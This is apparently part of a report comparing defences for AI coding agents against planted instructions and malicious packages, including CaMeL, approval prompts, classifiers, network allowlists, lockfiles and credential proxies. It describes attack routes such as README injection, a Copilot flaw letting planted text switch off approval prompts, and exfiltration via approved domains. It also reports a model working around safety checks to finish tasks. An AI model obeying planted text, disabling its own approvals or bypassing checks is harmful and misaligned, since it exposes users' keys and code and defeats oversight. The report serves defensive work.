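Training, probes and rules all leave one model reading hostile text and choosing what to do next. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, divides the work so that this doesn't happen:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make and how each result feeds into the next.
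2. Conventional software runs the program. When a step requires understanding a web page or an email, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.
3. The software labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against fixed rules, and it blocks the call or asks the user if the rules forbid it.

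If a developer asks the agent to copy a maintainer's email address from a README into a contact file, text planted in the README could cause the second model to return the wrong address. The planted text couldn't add a step that uploads a key, because the planning model had already written the steps without access to the README.

An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. The protection therefore reduced the completion rate by seven percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that the agent could otherwise do. Maloyan and Namiot write that CaMeL "achieves provable security on 77% of AgentDojo tasks", which wrongly suggests that the other 23% were insecure.

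This defence would probably limit agents more in coding than in AgentDojo's tasks, which involve email, banking, travel and office chat. In those tasks, a model can often plan the steps in advance. An agent setting up an unfamiliar project can't, because the steps are in the README. The planning model must either read the README, which removes the protection, or guess how to build the software. A compromise would be to let the planning model read the developer's own repository but send web pages and bug reports to the second model.

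CaMeL also doesn't check whether the code that a tool call brings in is safe. If the user asks for a package whose latest version is malicious, installing that version still follows the plan.

### Asking the user

Approval prompts work best against a command that is obviously suspicious, such as one that sends a password file to an unknown server. They are much less useful when the agent asks to install a package, because the prompt shows the package's name but not what its code does.

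People often miss even the obvious cases. In Anthropic's study, paid testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands when they were fresh, and they caught fewer as the session went on. The decline supports a common explanation, approval fatigue, in which people click through so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. Fatigue doesn't explain the early misses, though, so on these figures asking less often would help but wouldn't make approval reliable.

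The agent must also be unable to change the approval settings. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that allowed planted text to make the agent switch off its own approval prompts. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to make that change. Agents can also bypass safeguards without an attacker's involvement. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety checks to finish a task in under 0.01% of its outputs.

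Anthropic now relies less on people. In auto mode, Claude Code's default, a classifier checks each potentially dangerous tool call and blocks it if necessary, while the probes inspect incoming content. In tests of browser agents, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded with these safeguards off and none succeeded with them on. That is far better than the testers did, but the attacks came from earlier work on Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody had tuned them to get past auto mode. The coding tests used only the probes, so they don't show how much the classifier would add.

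A person can also review the work afterwards. OpenAI advises Codex users always to check the agent's output and work log. This review can catch a backdoor before the code reaches a product, but it comes too late to prevent the theft of a key.

### Network limits

By default, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex goes offline once its setup script has installed what the project needs. Planted text that the agent reads after that can't make it fetch or send anything over the network. This protects much less against a malicious package that the setup script installs, because the package's code can run while the network is still open.

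How much working offline hinders an agent depends on the task. An agent fixing a bug in a familiar project can often work offline, because the developer knows what to install beforehand. An agent setting up an unknown project usually discovers what else it needs to install as it goes, so it would soon get stuck without a connection.

Developers can turn on internet access separately for each environment. They can start with an empty list of allowed domains, OpenAI's preset list, or no restriction, and can add their own domains to either list. Restricting the agent to HTTP methods that retrieve information can block uploads, but it can also break harmless work. Cloning a Git repository over the web, for example, normally uses a blocked method.

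By default, Claude Code's cloud version can reach only an allowlist of common development sites, which is more convenient than having no access but less safe. On a developer's own computer, an optional sandbox can restrict the domains that shell commands reach, but the page-fetching tool needs its own limits.

Judging by Boundary-Bench, an allowlist costs fairly little in finished work.

### Why an allowlist leaves some risk

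An allowlist limits which domains an agent can reach, but it doesn't control who publishes on them. Attackers can serve files from approved domains, as Rehberger did in his attack on Codex, and receive stolen data through them, as the attacker behind the Miasma worm did.

In the earlier example, which used invented figures, each fetch carried a 0.1% risk of theft, and the chance of at least one theft in 1,000 fetches was 63%. If an allowlist keeps out 90% of the hostile content, the same formula gives a risk of 0.01% per fetch and about 10% over 1,000 fetches.

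An allowlist may hardly change the last factor, the chance that the agent sends data once it has reached the attacker's content. The list does limit where the agent can send data, but content that gets past it is on an approved site, and the attacker can often receive data through the same site. An allowlist therefore protects poorly against attackers who use shared domains, though it works well against those who use only their own.

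A shorter list of allowed domains protects better than a general one. A Python project may need only the registry's own domains, not the code hosts and cloud services on the preset list. A company can also keep its own read-only copy of approved packages and let the agent contact nothing else. An attacker then has to get something malicious into that copy, and has no obvious way to get data out. However, the company has to maintain the copy, and developers will complain when a package is missing. Reputation filters take less work, but Unit 42's results suggest they are weakest against new domains.

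### Package controls

Developers usually pin dependencies with a lockfile, which also records a fingerprint of each package's contents. If the package manager installs only what the lockfile lists, a harmful new release has no effect until someone updates the file.

A waiting period serves a similar purpose for packages that a project hasn't pinned. The package manager ignores any version younger than, say, a week, which gives scanners and other users time to discover a problem. The delay doesn't help if every user waits and nobody inspects the new version in the meantime.

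Neither control would have helped in every known incident. The table considers three packages described earlier.

| Package | An older version pinned | A one-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Cline, available for about eight hours | Would have prevented the installation | Would have prevented it |
| codexui-android, which stole tokens for about a month | Would have helped only with a version from before the theft began | Would have delayed the theft |
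| function-color, from a campaign unnoticed for about two years | Would not have applied, because the project did not already use it | Probably would not have helped |

Software that recognized function-color as malicious stopped the third one. A company that uses coding agents therefore needs to check entirely new packages as well as new versions of old ones. Harnesses could help by asking for approval when an agent adds a package the project has never used, but not when it installs what the lockfile lists.

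Both controls also delay good updates. A project that pins everything keeps its old security flaws until someone updates it, and a waiting period delays an urgent fix for as long as it delays malware, unless the developer can make an exception. If an installation is blocked, an agent may also look for the same package elsewhere, so the network limits have to block those sources too.

### Credentials the agent never holds

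The surest way to stop a key from leaking is to keep it off the machine where the agent works. If the agent needs a service that requires a key, a separate program can receive the agent's request, attach the key and pass the request on. Anthropic offers a setup like this for its cloud sessions. A hostile package could search the whole container without finding the key.

The package could still misuse the service during the session, since the separate program can't easily tell its requests from the agent's. The damage depends on what the key allows. A key that can read one project for an hour is much less useful to an attacker than one that can publish software indefinitely. Cline could have blocked the route into its release job by giving that job separate storage, even if Claude had obeyed every planted instruction.

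This defence works however clever the attacker's text is, but it mainly protects credentials. The agent still needs access to the project's source code, which may also be valuable.

### Better models or outside limits?

Researchers and vendors disagree about how much to rely on the model itself to resist planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's contest attacks, the attack success rate after 15 tries fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If that trend continued, planted instructions might become a minor problem without cutting agents off from the internet. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, though it too expects better models to help.

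Later results make this case look weaker. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Opus 5's rate on the contest attacks after 15 tries was 4.8%, up from 2.0%. Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios since the earlier result, and some requests now went to an older model. Attacks got through to Opus 5 at least once in seven of 110 browser scenarios, and auto mode stopped them all. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from the software around the model.

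Maloyan and Namiot want the limits built into the design of the system rather than added as filters. David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly advises developers to rely on conventional safeguards that constrain what the system can do. Wu and colleagues' own defence depends on the model following its prompt, but they acknowledge that a separate check can block an action whether or not the model follows it.

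Much of the disagreement is about how capable attackers will be. The planted text that researchers have found in the wild is mostly crude, and current models resist most of it. Shade shows that a patient attacker with automated tools can do far better, and such tools will get cheaper. A company that relies on the model to resist attacks is assuming that criminals won't adopt these tools soon, and it may find out that it was wrong only after a theft. It doesn't need that assumption if it limits the agent's network access and credentials.

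Outside limits, however, do little to stop an agent from adding a backdoor, which it can do without an outside connection. The only protection then may be a model that detects the planted text or a person who reads the finished work. Against theft, the limits should come first, because they can remove the secret or the route for sending it out. A developer who can't accept them, perhaps because the agent has to explore unfamiliar projects online, can still run the agent in a container with no valuable credentials and delete the container afterwards.
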